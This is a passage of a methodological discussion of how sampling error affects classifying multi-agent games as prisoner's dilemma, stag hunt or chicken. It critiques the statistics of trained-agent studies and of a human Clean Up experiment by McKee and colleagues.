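Suppose a researcher trains ten independent sets of cooperators and defectors and calculates greed for each. The ten values average 1, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about −1.5 to 3.5, so greed could be positive or negative. The table shows this result and three other invented ones, assuming that the remaining dilemma conditions clearly hold:

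| Greed (interval) | Fear (interval) | Types still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (1 to 5) | 4 (2 to 6) | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 (−1.5 to 3.5) | 4 (2 to 6) | Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt |
| 3 (1 to 5) | −1 (−3 to 1) | Prisoner's dilemma or chicken |
| 1 (−1.5 to 3.5) | 1 (−1 to 3) | All three, or no dilemma |

With the same average and spread, the researcher would need about 50 training runs before the interval for greed excluded zero.

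Subtracting R from T within each training run is better than comparing separate intervals for T and R. Both payoffs may be higher in a run that produces generally skilful agents, and subtraction removes that shared variation. Separate intervals can overlap even when T is above R in every run.

*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) proves that if every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value, an equilibrium of the estimated game is a 2ε-equilibrium of the true one. The factor of two is needed because one payoff may be too high by ε while the payoff it is compared with is too low by ε. By the same reasoning, the estimated signs of greed and fear are correct if both differences are larger than 2ε in absolute value.

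This margin differs widely between the two environments of Lerer and Peysakhovich. With amTFT as the cooperator, greed in the Coin Game is −31, so its sign could change only if at least one payoff were wrong by 15 points or more. In their version of Pong, R is −2 and T is −4, so greed is also negative and the game is again a stag hunt, but an error of just over 1 point in each payoff could reverse the sign. The paper's summary measures for Pong differ from its full table of payoffs by up to 3 points, so the classification of Pong is insecure.

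Sampling error can also make a combination of strategies look like an equilibrium when it isn't one. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) tested an estimation algorithm on a game with 32 combinations of strategies and a single pure equilibrium. The algorithm wrongly classified some other combinations as equilibria, though less often with more samples.

*Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) is a good model for reporting such uncertainty. When learned defectors replaced randomly moving ones, the group's welfare changed by −45, with an interval from −96 to 4. The change was negative in seven of ten training runs. The paper states that this difference cannot be distinguished from zero. A reader who saw only the −45 would probably have taken it for a real decline.

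### A statistical test with human players

McKee and colleagues tested the dilemma conditions on 120 people who played Clean Up in groups of five. Each group played 14 episodes, half of them with the players identifiable and half anonymously. The researchers classified a player as a cooperator in any episode in which the player spent at least 76 steps cleaning. An algorithm chose this cut-off to make the players within each category as similar as possible. The payoffs were the average numbers of apples collected:

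| Condition | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection | 372.2 and 109.6 | Met |
| Mutual cooperation beats cooperating alone | 372.2 and 150.0 | Met |
| Fear: mutual defection beats cooperating alone | 109.6 and 150.0 | Not met |
| Greed: defecting alone beats mutual cooperation | 465.5 and 372.2 | Met |

Greed is about 93 apples and fear is about −40, as in chicken. This agrees with the results for trained networks and language models in Clean Up. The fear difference is clearly negative, rather than just too small to detect.

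The researchers then combined the four tests into one. They merged the results for fear and greed, because a social dilemma needs only one of them, and took the weakest of the three remaining results as the overall result, which was still highly significant. The combined test shows that the game is a social dilemma, but only the separate tests for fear and greed show which type it is.

The tests probably overstate statistical significance because they treat episodes as independent. One comparison must use at least 66 episode averages, but there were only 24 groups, so some groups count several times. The players also chose how much to clean, so groups in which everyone cooperated may have been more skilful than groups in which nobody did. That would exaggerate the benefit of cooperation. Assigning roles at random would remove this problem.

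The payoffs also leave out the fines that players could impose on one another. Each fine took 4 points from the player imposing it and 40 from the player receiving it, and each apple was worth 1 point. A free-rider fined three times would lose 120 points, more than the 93 gained by defecting. The result therefore describes the incentive to clean when fines are ignored, which may differ from the incentive the players faced.

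McKee and colleagues also used regression, which needs no cut-off. For each step that players cleaned above their group's average, they collected 0.97 fewer apples relative to the group's average harvest. For each additional step in the group's average cleaning, the average harvest was 3.69 apples higher. The researchers take these opposite signs as evidence of a social dilemma.

Opposite signs are not enough, however, because the individual result compares players in the same group. In a group of five, a player who cleans for one more step raises the group's average by 0.2 steps and their own distance from it by 0.8. If both relationships were causal, the player's own harvest would change by

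3.69 × 0.2 − 0.97 × 0.8 ≈ −0.04 apples

This is practically zero, and given the uncertainty in the two estimates, it could have either sign. The regression therefore doesn't establish that individuals gain by cleaning less. A straight line also averages over the range where cleaning benefits the individual and the range where it doesn't, so in a game like chicken the two effects can cancel out. The payoff diagram shows the two ranges separately and is better evidence of greed.

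*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports the same combination of regression and payoff diagram, with identical figures for the same 120 participants. The two papers therefore provide only one human test of Clean Up.
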